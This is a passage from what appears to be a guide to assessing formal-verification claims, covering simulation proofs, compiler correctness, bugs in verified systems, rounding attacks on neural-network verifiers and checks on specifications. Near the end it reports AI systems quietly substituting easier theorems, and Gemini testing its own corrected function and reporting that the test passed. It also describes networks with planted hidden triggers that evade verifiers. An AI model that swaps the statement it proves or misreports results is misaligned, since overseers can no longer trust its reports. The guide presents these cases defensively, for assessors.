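- If |x| ≤ 2, then |0.5x + w| ≤ 0.5|x| + |w| ≤ 1 + 1 = 2.

So "|x| is at most 2" is an invariant, and the specification holds with half a degree to spare. The tool doesn't have to find the best bound. The 2.5-degree limit itself would also have worked, since 0.5 × 2.5 + 1 = 2.25, which is less than 2.5.

An engineer who is unsure how strong the sunshine gets might use a model in which |w| can be as large as 1.2. Let s ~ m mean that x has the same value in s and m. The model covers the real room because each system step uses some w with |w| at most 1, and the model can take the same step with the same w. The bound in the model is 2.4, because 0.5 × 2.4 + 1.2 = 2.4. This is below 2.5, so the model is safe and the proof transfers to the room.

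If the real disturbance can reach 1.3, neither model covers the room any longer. Starting from x = 1 with w = 1.3 every minute, the error goes

1, 1.8, 2.2, 2.4, 2.5, 2.55,

and breaks the limit in the fifth minute. The proof about the model was correct throughout.

The limit stops holding when the largest disturbance, W, exceeds 1.25. If W is at most 1.25 and |x| is at most 2.5, the next error is at most 0.5 × 2.5 + 1.25 = 2.5, so the limit always holds. If W is greater than 1.25, suppose that x starts at 1 and w equals W every minute. After k minutes

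x = 2W − (2W − 1)/2^k,

which gets as close as one likes to 2W. Since 2W is more than 2.5, the error eventually breaks the limit.

| Largest disturbance W | Value that the worst error approaches | Limit of 2.5 | Covered by the model with 1.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Holds | Yes |
| 1.2 | 2.4 | Holds | Yes |
| 1.25 | 2.5 | Holds | No |
| 1.3 | 2.6 | Breaks | No |

The third row shows that a system can be safe even though the proof doesn't transfer to it. Another example is a single disturbance of 1.3 in an otherwise normal room: if |x| is at most 2 before the disturbance, it is at most 2.3 afterwards. In both cases the assessor needs a new proof, and here one exists.

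### Which properties transfer

Safety is the easiest property to transfer. Others need extra conditions, and for some a simulation in this direction is no help at all.

| Property | Does it transfer? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing bad ever happens | Yes | Nothing |
| Every endless run behaves in a certain way | Yes | Related states must agree on the facts in the specification |
| Some run reaches the goal | No | A real run, or a model whose steps the system can all take |
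| The system never gets stuck | No | A separate proof of progress |
| Every run finishes | Only with exactly one model step per system step | Otherwise, a measure that decreases; with several threads, usually fairness |
| Secrets stay secret | No | Conditions that compare pairs of runs |

"Whenever someone presses the button on floor 3, the cabin later arrives there" is a *universal temporal property*, a claim about how every run unfolds over time. Clarke and colleagues prove that all such properties in their logic transfer from the model to the system, by the same argument as for safety. Each endless run of the system has a matching run of the model, and the model's run has the property, so the system's run does too.

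Because of the word "endless", condition 2 requires nothing of a system that takes no steps. A model in which the cabin always arrives therefore also covers a lift that has jammed between floors, since the jammed lift makes no move that needs a match. The engineer can fix this by describing the jammed lift as taking endless steps that change nothing. The model has no match for those steps, so condition 2 fails and the engineer notices the problem.

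A proof that some run of the model reaches a goal may not hold for the system, because the model can allow runs that the system doesn't. Cousot and Cousot give a program with a loop that repeats while n is not 0 or b is true. Because b stays true, the loop never ends. Suppose a model leaves out b. When n is 0, the model doesn't determine whether the loop continues, so it allows both possibilities, and one of its runs ends. "Some run ends" is therefore true of the model but false of the program. It is usually easier to prove that a goal is reachable by running the system until it reaches the goal.

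A proof that the model is free from deadlock, a state in which no part can move, may also fail to hold for the system, because the model may have a way out that the system lacks. Clarke and colleagues therefore advise proving that the system will make progress, not merely that it could. One of the three adds in a footnote that this is what people want anyway.

A proof that the model always finishes may not hold for the system. It does hold if each system step matches exactly one model step, because an endless run of the system would then give an endless run of the model. But a real program often takes thousands of small steps where the model takes one, so many proofs allow a system step to match no model step. Suppose a program prints a report and stops, and its model has only those two steps. Before it stops, the real program repeatedly checks whether the printer has answered. The model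 has no printer, so each check matches no model step. If the printer is off, the program checks forever, although its model always stops.

Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, calls this "infinite stuttering". A *measure* prevents it. This is a whole number, such as the number of checks left before the program gives up, that must get smaller at every unmatched step. Since it can't go below zero, the model must eventually take a step. *On Strong Observational Refinement and Forward Simulation* (2021) likewise adds a progress condition, because simulation alone does not preserve guarantees that something eventually happens.

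Proofs about programs with several threads (parts that run side by side) also need *fairness*, the assumption that no thread waits forever for its turn. Suppose one thread waits for a signal from another, and a faulty compiler deletes the sender. The compiled program then waits forever. The original program can also wait forever, but only if the computer never gives the sender a turn. If a proof could match the compiled program's run to this unrealistic one, it could wrongly show that the compiler is correct. *A Higher-Order Logic for Concurrent Termination-Preserving Refinement* (2017) therefore requires each fair run of the compiled program to match a fair run of the original.

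A program can leak a secret even if its model does not and every step of the program is one the model can take. Suppose the model prints 0 or 1 at random, whatever the user's secret bit is, so nobody can learn the secret from its output. If the real program prints the secret bit itself, it reveals the secret, but the model still simulates it perfectly because the model can print either value.

This is because secrecy is a property of several runs together. Runs with different secrets must look the same from outside. The model satisfies this because it has runs with both outputs for each secret, and the program leaks because it drops half of those runs. Kestrel Institute's *Hyperproperties Project* describes the general problem. *Refinement* usually means that an implementation has no runs that its specification lacks, and removing runs can make a secure system insecure. *A Few Remarks About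 Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) warns that a malicious developer can exploit this freedom by hiding extra data in an implementation and using it to change results. It also says that the problem's usual name, the "refinement paradox", may be an overstatement, since refinement is meant to preserve what a specification describes, not every property of the specification itself.

Such leaks also occur in realistic code. *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (2019) examines a *stack* that several threads can use at once. A stack is a store from which a program takes the newest item first. The shared stack refines a simple stack that does one thing at a time, but an attacker who chooses the order in which the threads run can make the value taken from the shared stack equal a secret.

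Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems*, study message queues in a multiprocessor operating system. A thread may send messages to a second thread, but the second may not pass information back. One version of the "send" function reports an error when the receiver's queue is full. The receiver decides when to empty its queue, so it can signal to the sender through these errors. This version and a secure one both refine the same specification under an ordinary simulation.

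Their solution adds a condition to every matched step. The security policy must treat the system step and the model step alike, and if the system step changes what another thread can see, the model step must do so too. With this method they found two covert channels in the multicore version of ARINC 653, a safety standard for operating systems, and proved a revised design secure. The proof doesn't cover timing leaks, which their model excludes.

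*Witnessing Secure Compilation* (2019) gives another set of conditions, for compilers. Finished states may match only finished states, and two compiled runs must agree on their public variables at the start and end exactly when the matching source runs do. An assessor checking a secrecy claim should therefore ask which extra condition the proof used, because refinement or simulation alone does not show that secrecy carries over from the model to the system.

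### From source code to machine code

Many proofs are about source code, but the computer runs the compiled code. Leroy's CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that covers compilation. Its back end translates programs to machine-level code through a series of intermediate languages, and each translation has its own simulation proof.

The user needs every behaviour of the compiled program to be a behaviour of the source program. Leroy mostly proves the reverse, that every behaviour of the source also occurs in the compiled code, because it is easier. This is enough for CompCert because its target language is deterministic. With given inputs, the compiled code has only one behaviour, so it must be the source's. Without determinism, the compiled code could also do things the source does not, and the easier proof would normally be no use for safety.

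Leroy uses "forward simulation" for the easier direction, which is showing that the implementation can match the specification's steps. Researchers on concurrent programs use the same term for showing that the specification can match the implementation's steps. An assessor should therefore ask which of the two a proof shows.

CompCert's theorem is also limited to source programs that cannot "go wrong", for example by dividing by zero. The compiler may delete a division whose result the program never uses, so a program that should crash may keep running instead. The theorem guarantees nothing about the compiled code unless someone has separately proved that the source program is free of such errors.

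Instead of verifying a compiler, one can check each translation after it is made. A *validator* compares the source and compiled programs and accepts the pair only if it can establish that they match. Leroy shows that if the validator is proved correct, the translations it accepts are as trustworthy as those of a verified compiler, even if the compiler is full of bugs. The same reasoning applies when an AI system does the translating.

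A compiler is *fully abstract* if two source programs behave alike in every context exactly when their compiled versions do. *Preserving Separation Logic Specifications through Compilation* (2026) points out that full abstraction doesn't guarantee that a property of a particular program survives compilation. The paper instead uses a simulation that connects each step to the logical specification of what the step does.

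### What to demand in writing

Whoever supplies a verified result should state three things for every transfer on which it depends: the relation between system and model, the proof or test that it holds, and the person or tool that established it. For the heating controller, the record might look like this:

| Transfer | Relation | Evidence | Established by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model to source code | x in the model equals the variable `error` in the code | Proof of the start, step and bad-state conditions | AI system; a proof assistant checked the proof |
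| Source code to machine code | Every behaviour of the machine code is one of the source | The compiler's theorem, and a proof that the source cannot go wrong | The compiler's authors; the static analyser used on the source |
| Controller to room | `error` equals the real error, and \|w\| is at most 1.2 | 40 days of measurements | The heating engineer |

The last row needs a test instead of a proof. From any two readings a minute apart, the engineer can calculate the disturbance as w = (new x) − 0.5 × (old x). If the room was 0.8 degrees too warm and is now 1.7 degrees too warm, w was 1.7 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.3. A single value that large, if the readings are accurate, shows that the model does not cover the room. Forty days without one make the assumption more plausible but don't prove it, and they are weaker evidence if all forty were in winter.

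The last column matters because the same person or AI system often writes both the model and the argument that the model fits the system. A machine-checked proof is enough when both sides are formal, as in the first row, but if one side is physical, somebody who did not build the model should examine the measurements. If a cell is empty, the claim has not been established from that row on. A supplier who can fill in only the first row has shown that the source code keeps |x| within 2.5 under the stated assumptions, but has shown nothing about the room.

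## Look for behaviour that the model leaves out

The behaviour missing from a model is usually something mundane, such as a full disk, a duplicated network packet or a rounded number. The proof doesn't cover it, so nothing in the proof points to it. Several research groups have looked for such omissions in verified systems, and an assessor can start with the places where they found them.

### Three verified distributed systems

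A distributed system runs on several computers that keep copies of the same data and have to agree on it, even when one of them crashes. The rules for reaching agreement are called protocols, and programmers often get them wrong. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They read the code, wrote tests, and built a fuzzer that reordered and duplicated network packets and made disk operations fail. They found 16 bugs:

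| Part | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer (the code between the verified part and the network or disk) | 11 | Verdi erased its old snapshot of the data before saving the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet still passed verification after the researchers disabled its filter for duplicate requests |
| Verification tools | 3 | When the prover crashed, IronFleet's build tool reported every program as verified |
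| Protocols | 0 | None in more than eight months of searching |

Of the shim-layer bugs, five involved communication, three involved the disk and three involved resource limits. Nine could crash or hang a server, even though the systems are meant to survive crashes. IronFleet had the fewest unverified components of the three systems and no shim-layer bugs.

One of Chapar's bugs shows how a correct proof can fail to protect the user. Chapar's servers sent each other updates over UDP, which may lose, repeat or reorder packets, but its algorithms assumed a reliable network. Suppose a user stores "NA" under a key and then replaces it with "Request". A second user reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under another key. If the network then delivers the "NA" packet again, the server applies it again, and a third user can see the reply but not the request. Chapar's proof was supposed to rule this out.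 The developers correctly answered that the guarantee holds if the network behaves as the model assumes, but UDP doesn't behave that way.

Even code generated from verified source can fail. Verdi's proof didn't cover memory use, and one generated function called itself once for each log entry that another server had missed. When a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of stack memory and crashed the leading server.

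The bug in IronFleet's build tool could appear whenever the prover stopped abruptly, for instance because the computer ran out of memory. The researchers found it because of another bug. The download contained a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover couldn't start. The build tool read the line that reported no errors but not the next line, which reported that the prover had stopped, so even a program that asserted "false" passed. An assessor can test for this kind of fault in a minute by giving the tools a program with an obvious error and checking that they reject it. Fonseca and colleagues recommend doing so at least for every release build.

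These findings describe the prototypes as they were in 2017. The developers confirmed the problems and, by publication, had fixed all three faults in the verification tools. IronFleet's developers, however, did not regard the missing guarantee about duplicate requests as a bug.

### A verified compiler under random testing

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Each program has only one correct result, so if two compilers produce different results, at least one is wrong. In three years the researchers reported more than 325 bugs to 11 compiler teams. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

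One of the 11 was CompCert, Leroy's verified compiler. Six of its bugs were in the front end, which reads C source code and which nobody had yet verified. For example, CompCert treated `-1 <= (1 && x)` as false, although `1 && x` is always 0 or 1.

Two more bugs came from a gap in CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. One instruction reserves memory and stores the amount in 16 bits, which allows about 32,000 bytes. The model left out this limit, and CompCert produced an instruction to reserve 44,432 bytes. The code was correct according to the model, but the real processor has no such instruction. Luckily, the assembler, which processes CompCert's output, rejected it.

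Csmith found bugs in the middle part of all the other compilers, where code is optimised, but none in that part of CompCert. After about six years of processor time, it had not found a case where CompCert's development version of early 2011 produced wrong code. By then, the main developer had extended the verified part to cover C's integer conversions and similar rules, partly in response to the bug reports.

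This is strong evidence for the verified part, but it doesn't rule out remaining bugs. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) point out that Csmith also stopped finding bugs in the mainstream compilers GCC and LLVM, while other methods were still finding many. A random generator has biases, so its programs may never exercise some parts of a compiler.

### The assumptions that seL4 publishes

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs may use memory and devices. Its proof covers the C code and, on some processors, the compiled binary as well. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proof takes for granted:

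| Assumption | What lies outside the proof |
|---|---|
| Assembly code is correct | About 340 lines on ARM processors, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel |
| Hardware works as modelled | Faults, tampering, and use outside the permitted operating conditions |
| Hardware management is correct | Control of the caches and of the processor's table of recent address translations |
| Boot code is correct | About 1,200 lines that start the kernel |
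| The conditions on virtual memory are complete | Any condition that the proof's authors forgot to include |
| Devices leave the kernel's memory alone | Devices with direct memory access (DMA), which can write to memory without going through the processor |
| The model includes every channel that could leak information | Timing, among others |

The seL4 project acknowledges that the last assumption, which applies only to the confidentiality theorem, is false. The theorem is still valid, but it covers only the channels in the model.

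Direct memory access (DMA) probably matters most to the ordinary user, because whoever builds the complete system chooses the devices. A network card with DMA could overwrite the kernel, so its driver needs its own proof. The user also has to check the exact processor and settings, since some seL4 proofs don't cover every platform and configuration.

The list has become shorter over the years. The original proof assumed that the compiler was correct, but on supported processors an automatic tool now checks the binary against the C code, so users no longer need to trust the compiler or the linker. The project has also proved an earlier version of the boot code correct. If a supplier has no such list, that doesn't mean it makes fewer assumptions.

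### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

In exact arithmetic, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 is 1. In double precision, the usual format for numbers with fractions, it is 0.

A double-precision number has 53 binary digits of precision, so it can represent every whole number up to 2^53 (about 9 × 10^15), but only even numbers between 2^53 and 2^54. The computer therefore rounds 10^16 + 1 to 10^16, and subtracting 10^16 leaves 0. If it subtracts first, it gets (10^16 − 10^16) + 1, which is 1. The order makes no difference for real numbers, so a proof about them would show that dividing by (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 is safe, but the running program would divide by zero.

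Careful toolmakers protect their intervals against rounding by moving the lower end down and the upper end up whenever a result doesn't fit. That keeps the exact answer inside the interval, but it may not be enough for the running program:

| Order in the tool | Intervals | Contains the exact answer, 1? | Contains the program's answer, 0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1, then subtract 10^16 | [10^16, 10^16 + 2], then [0, 2] | Yes | Yes |
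| Subtract 10^16, then add 1 | [0, 0], then [1, 1] | Yes | No |

The second calculation contains no mistake. It is sound for the real-number model and unsound for a program that adds first.

### Verified neural networks with counterexamples

A neural network adds up a very large number of products, and the order of the additions can depend on the processor, the software library and even how many inputs the network handles at once. Most proofs about networks leave this out. A typical claim is *robustness*, which means that the network still gives a certain image the same label if no pixel changes by more than a small amount ε.

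Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found counterexamples to such claims. They trained one network on handwritten digits and another on small colour photographs, and used the verifier MIPVerify, which is meant to settle every case. Their attack has three steps:

1. Darken an image until MIPVerify only just reports the network as robust for it.
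2. Use the verifier to find the permitted change that brings the network closest to a different label.
3. Keep adding tiny random changes, within the permitted range, until rounding errors tip the network over to the other label.

They tried this on 32 images from each set, with five ways of computing the network in PyTorch, a software library. Of the 320 attempts, 82 succeeded, 16 with digits and 66 with photographs. Each time, the network changed its label even though MIPVerify had reported that no permitted change could make it do so.

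The attack targets images for which the claim only just holds, so this doesn't mean that a quarter of verified results are wrong. But *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports counterexamples even near test images that haven't been darkened or otherwise altered, within the distance that was supposed to be safe.

Jia and Rinard reject the repair of proving robustness for ε = 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999, because nobody has proved that such a margin is large enough and the network's designer can make the rounding errors matter more. They demonstrated this on CROWN, a verifier that over-approximates. CROWN had not certified the original network for any of the darkened digits, but it certified a specially built network, for which they then found counterexamples.

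Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that the problem is more general. They consider simple sums, which every neural network contains:

- If the tool adds in exactly the same order as the deployed program, with the same precision and rounding, its interval contains the program's answer.
- If the program may add in any order, there are inputs and an order for the tool with which some possible answer falls outside the tool's interval.

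For the experiments, they hid small detectors in a network that reads handwritten digits. One calculates 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, which is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, and the network gives wrong labels when it detects the precision that the attacker has chosen. Its accuracy was 98.11% in one precision and 0.11% in the other. Three more networks reacted to the order of addition. The researchers ran those three in eight environments and gave all the designs to eight verifiers in ten set-ups:

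| What triggers the wrong labels | Set-ups that missed it | Environments in which it went off |
|---|---|---|
| A different precision from the verifier's | 10 of 10 | The chosen precision |
| Order of addition, easy to detect | 0 of 10 | 5 of 8 |
| Order of addition, harder | 6 of 10 | 1 of 8 |
| Order of addition, hardest | 10 of 10 | 0 of 8 |

The precision trigger is the most worrying because every set-up missed it and it does ruin the network. The hardest order trigger shows a gap in the verifiers, but it never caused a failure in the environments tested. The researchers planted all these triggers, so the experiment isn't evidence that ordinary networks contain anything similar. But a stranger could plant one too, so a verifier's approval alone isn't enough reason to accept a stranger's network.

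Szász and colleagues don't offer a verifier that solves the problem. They expect a solution to need strong assumptions about the deployed program, such as a fixed order of addition that the verifier follows exactly. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting the network to values so coarse that the program can round away every small error.

### Testing verifiers with planted counterexamples

A verifier can also be wrong about its own model. This is hard to notice when it reports "proved" for a difficult problem and no other tool can find a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (2024) therefore tests verifiers on networks with known errors. It trains the networks to give wrong answers on chosen inputs and correct answers on most others nearby. The training also makes the errors hard to find with the quick searches that many verifiers run first, so the verifier has to attempt a real proof. The collection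 has 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples, and any verifier that reports "proved" for one of these cases is wrong.

The annual competition for neural-network verifiers has adopted the idea. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every problem in that year's version had a counterexample, so a verifier that reported none existed probably had a bug. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes a version that adds a network of a different design. The team behind the verifier α,β-CROWN proposed both versions.

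A verifier that passes doesn't make these particular mistakes, but it could still miss a trigger that depends on the order of addition. Every set-up that Szász and colleagues tested missed this kind of trigger. Assessors can test their own systems the same way, by planting a known error and checking whether the tool reports it.

### From a verified implementation to a Python patch

AI systems often prove something about a translation of the code instead of the code itself. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) does this for 500 real problem reports from Python projects. For each report, AI agents wrote a specification of the repair and an implementation in a language that a verifier can handle. A verifier or a proof assistant then checked that the implementation meets the specification. The actual repair, however, is a *patch*, a change to the project's Python code.

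A repair usually calls other functions in the project or in a library. Proving all of these correct would take far too long, so the proof assumes a statement, called an axiom, about what each one does. The claim is then that the patch solves the problem and passes the project's hidden tests if the implementation meets the specification and the patch does the same as the implementation.

Ma and colleagues say that this claim "is not a proof" and that it depends on two things. One is that the axioms are true of the real functions. To test this, the pipeline runs each function on random inputs and on inputs that AI agents choose to try to break the axiom, and it rejects the axiom after a single violation. The pipeline also confirms that the repair doesn't change the function.

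The second trust point is that the patch matches the verified implementation. For the reference solutions, the pipeline compares a runnable copy of the implementation with the repaired Python function on at least 100,000 inputs. With Nagini, a verifier for Python, the copy is the verified code without its annotations. With Lean, or with Velvet, a verifier built on Lean, an AI agent has to translate the implementation back into Python. The researchers call this translation the weakest link. AI auditors also compare the implementation with the patch step by step. They allow a step to differ only if it uses a data type that the verifier can express, or if an axiom stands in for a call to an unchanged function.

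One repair concerns a plotting library that cut off part of a histogram. The specification requires the smallest box that contains every point of the plot, and the Lean version finds it by comparing coordinates stored as exact fractions. Python plotting code normally uses floating-point numbers instead. This difference is mostly harmless here, because comparing two numbers doesn't involve rounding. But floating-point arithmetic also has a special value, "not a number", that no fraction corresponds to, and an assessor should ask how the patch handles it.

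If the two versions agreed on 100,000 inputs drawn at random from what users type, we could be 95% confident that they differ on fewer than about 3 in 100,000 of all such inputs. The evidence is weaker when the inputs come from a generator, because a generator doesn't produce a fair sample of real use.

The study also shows that ordinary tests can miss a lot. Claude Opus 4.8, working without a specification or verifier, wrote patches that passed the hidden tests for 85.0% of the problems. Only 58.2% also survived a search for inputs on which the patch and the known correct repair give different results. When the researchers supplied a correct specification, the pass rate on the hidden tests rose to between 94.0% and 96.2%, depending on the verifier. When the model had to write its own specification, it did no better than without one, mostly because its specifications covered too little of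 the required behaviour.

In a second collection, 22 of 266 tasks failed with every verifier because a specification of inputs and outputs can't express what their patches change. Most of those patches only move or rename code, but others have side effects that users might care about.

### Whether such gaps make proof worthless

If verified systems still crash and verified networks still give wrong labels, it is fair to ask what the proof was for. The location of the bugs gives a fairly good answer for software:

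| System | Found in the verified part | Found outside it |
|---|---|---|
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar | No protocol bugs | 16 bugs |
| CompCert | No wrong-code bugs in the middle of the compiler | 6 bugs in the front end and 2 from the processor model, plus some crashes |
| lean-zip | No memory errors in about 106 million runs | 1 bug in the header reader and 1 in Lean's runtime |

Fonseca and colleagues also looked at a year of bug reports for four unverified distributed systems. Of 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. Still, protocols are where one would expect bugs, and no one found any protocol bugs in the verified systems. A bug can survive in verified code only if the programmer makes a mistake and the specification or the verifier has a matching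 one.

Proof also reduces the work of testing. In the distributed systems, the bugs were in parts that usually have only a few hundred lines, so testers could concentrate on those. The researchers designed a test kit after finding the bugs, and it detects 13 of the 16 automatically.

The objection is stronger for neural networks. Rounding affects almost every operation, so there is no small unverified part to test separately, and the counterexamples contradict the property that the verifier reported as proved. A robustness proof that ignores rounding is still useful evidence about accidental changes to an image, especially if the network's top label scores well above the others. But it gives no guarantee against an attacker who can choose the inputs or design the network.

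### Where to look, with a test for each place

The assessor can work through the following list alongside the supplier's written assumptions, starting with any place the assumptions don't mention.

| Place | What the model often omits | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Rounding, overflow, "not a number" | Run the same inputs in the deployed precision and in a much higher one, and change the order of long sums. Choose inputs for which the claim only just holds. |
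| Compiler | Unverified stages and limits of the processor | Compile random programs, and the system itself, with two unrelated compilers and several optimisation settings. Compare the results. |
| Hardware | Devices that write to memory, caches, faults | Compare every device and setting with the supplier's list. On a spare machine, make a device try to overwrite protected memory. |
| Libraries | Errors, size limits, functions that don't match their axioms | Run the real function on random inputs and check each assumption about it. Then make each call fail in turn. |
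| Concurrency | Unusual orders of events | Insert random delays, force the computer to switch threads at awkward moments, and repeat the run many times. |
| Input parsing | Incomplete, oversized or hostile input | Deliver a valid request in several pieces, put separators inside the data, and state false lengths. |
| Environment | Lost packets, full disks, crashes, too little memory | Drop, repeat and reorder packets. Stop the program during each disk write, restart it, and check the data. |

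A failed test gives an input or a sequence of events that the model didn't cover. The supplier can then repair the code or extend the model and prove the property again. The supplier can also add an assumption that excludes the case, but only if somebody can make sure that the case never happens in use. If the tests pass, the assessor should record which versions, settings and inputs they covered, because a new compiler or a different graphics card can bring back a gap that the old tests ruled out.

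## Check that the proved statement is the intended one

A proof checker checks a proof against a formal statement. It can't check that statement against what the user wanted, because that exists only in somebody's head or in an English sentence. Writing the intention down formally produces a second formal statement, and even a proof that the two are equivalent doesn't show that the second is right. A person eventually has to read a formal statement and decide whether it means what they wanted. Tests can show that a statement is wrong, and a statement that passes them deserves more trust, but they can't prove that it is right.

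### A specification for sorting

Suppose a programmer asks an AI system for a verified function that sorts a list of numbers. The obvious specification is "the output is ordered", meaning no number is smaller than the one before it. A function that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no numbers out of order. The proof takes one line, and a sound verifier will rightly accept it.

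The programmer can strengthen the specification until it excludes such functions. For the input [3, 1, 3], the correct output is [1, 3, 3]:

| Specification | [ ] | [0, 0, 0] | [1, 1, 3] | [1, 3, 3] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Ordered, same length as the input | Excluded | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Ordered, same length, same set of values | Excluded | Excluded | Allowed | Allowed |
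| Ordered, each value as often as in the input | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Allowed |

The last specification allows only one output for any list of numbers. The smallest number has to come first, since otherwise it would follow a larger one, and the same argument applies to the rest of the list.

A specification that only requires a sorting function to return the same items in order may still be too weak for some data. Someone who sorts customer orders by date may want those from the same day to stay in their original sequence, but this specification allows any sequence. It also sets no time limit, so a function that tries every arrangement of 50 numbers would pass, even though it would take longer than a human lifetime to finish.

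### Five ways to prove the wrong theorem

| Fault | Example with sorting | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Weak conclusion | The output is ordered | An empty list is good enough |
| Contradictory assumptions | The list has more than ten items and fewer than five | No list qualifies, so every function passes |
| Altered definition | "Ordered" means that the first item is no larger than the last | [1, 9, 2] counts as ordered |
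| Missing case | All the numbers in the list are different | A function that loses duplicates passes |
| Changed statement | The theorem is about a simpler function that the AI system wrote | The function in use may be wrong |

Contradictory assumptions produce a *vacuous proof*, which is valid but uninformative. "If A, then C" is true whenever A is false, so if A can never hold, the theorem is true for any C. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports an example from a collection of combinatorics problems. The formal statement was supposed to make N the shortest period of a sequence, so it assumed that no smaller number was a period. But zero is smaller than N, and every sequence repeats after zero steps, so the assumption could never hold and a prover could derive anything from it.

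Even definitions that nobody has altered can differ from ordinary usage. Lean assigns a value to every division, so 2/0 is 0. For natural numbers, 2 − 3 is also 0. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent translate into Lean the statement that a nonempty set of real square matrices, closed under products and inverses, contains the identity matrix. The Lean version looks identical to the original. But Lean's mathematics library, Mathlib, defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every assumption but lacks the identity matrix, so the Lean statement is false.

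A changed statement is particularly easy to miss when the AI system reports success. In *Bugs in LLM generated proofs* (2026), a message to a system safety mailing list, Jones describes AI systems that rewrite a question into one that is easier to prove, without showing that the two are the same. In the essay *Lies, damned lies, and proofs* (2026), the writers describe giving an early version of Google's Gemini a deliberately faulty sorting function and asking for a test. Gemini corrected the function, ran the test on its own version, and reported that the test passed.

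A good defence is to save a copy of the statement where the AI system can't edit it, then compare that copy with the statement that was proved. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes a set-up that makes this comparison after every round of work. *ProsaBuddy* (2026), on proofs about real-time systems, also requires that nothing outside the proof has changed, apart from imports of trusted libraries. This matters because changing a definition can change what a theorem means without changing its text.

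An AI system can also move the difficult part of a proof into the theorem's assumptions. Lean's list of axioms won't show this, so a reader has to look for such assumptions in the theorem statement. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), about a result in quantum computing, describes a stage at which the project openly turned an unproved premise into an explicit assumption of the theorem. The project's automatic axiom check could not have detected the change.

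### Reading the statement and testing its assumptions

The assessor should first read the statement with its definitions unfolded, replacing each name with its definition until only familiar terms remain. It also helps to work out a few small cases of each definition by hand, especially zero, the empty list and division by zero. Automatic checkers can flag likely defects. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran their checkers on about 10,000 problems from five collections, counting different versions of the same problem separately. Of the 4,833 findings, 398 came with a mechanical proof of the defect, such as a counterexample or a proof that the assumptions contradict each other.

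The amount a reviewer must read varies greatly between projects. The tool *Lean Atlas* (2026) picks out the definitions that can affect the meaning of a chosen theorem and leaves out whatever only the proof uses. In a project on the prime number theorem that consists mostly of proofs, it reduced the items to review by 99%. In a project on XMSS, a digital signature method, it reduced them by only 27.3% because most of the project consists of definitions.

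The next step is to prove that the assumptions can hold. One example is enough, but it should be typical. Suppose a sorting theorem assumes that all items are different, and its author writes this as "for all i and j, item i differs from item j", forgetting to exclude i = j. Since no item differs from itself, only the empty list meets the assumption. A tool that looks for any example will find the empty list and report that the assumption can hold. Trying to prove the assumption for a typical list such as [3, 1, 2] will reveal the mistake, because the proof will fail.

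The third test is to try to prove the negation. This is most useful before anyone has spent time on a proof, because many faulty statements, like the one about matrices, have a simple counterexample. Once somebody has proved "if A, then C", a proof of its negation would mean that the checker or the axioms are faulty. At that stage, the assessor can test for vacuity by keeping the assumptions and negating only the conclusion. If a tool can also prove "if A, then not C", then A can never hold.

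A similar trick works for problems with exactly one answer. If a prover can show that the answer is 5 and also 7, the formal statement is wrong. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) used this to flag 1.8% of the problems that GPT-5.6 Sol had translated and 5.4% of the statements from smaller, freely available translators. Two AI judges agreed that 187 of 225 flagged statements were unfaithful to the original problem and that 17 were faithful. When told that two answers had been proved, both judges changed their verdict to unfaithful on all 17.

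For all these searches, failure means little, because the prover may simply not be good enough.

### Examples, mutations and a second version

Running the specification on examples is the fourth test. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, use four kinds of example, and the faults they reveal differ in their consequences:

| Example | Mistake in the specification | Consequence |
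|---|---|---|
| Valid input | Excludes it | The proof doesn't cover this input |
| Invalid input | Allows it | The programmer has more to prove than necessary |
| Correct output | Excludes it | A correct program fails verification |
| Wrong output | Allows it | A wrong program can pass |

The first and last mistakes are the dangerous ones because the verifier can still report "proved". Test suites often contain only valid inputs with correct outputs, so someone has to add the wrong outputs. For sorting, the three wrong lists for [3, 1, 3] would be enough.

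It also helps to collect examples designed to expose errors. Agarwal and colleagues took theirs from Codeforces, a programming contest site where competitors try to break each other's programs. With these examples, they found faulty specifications that had passed all the official tests.

The assessor can then *mutate* the code by making a deliberate error, such as replacing "<" with ">", deleting a line or returning the input unchanged, and run the verifier again. If it still reports "proved", the specification doesn't exclude that error. Researchers found the gap in IronFleet's specification this way, by disabling the system's filter for duplicate requests. Some mutations don't change the code's result, so a person needs to check each one that passes.

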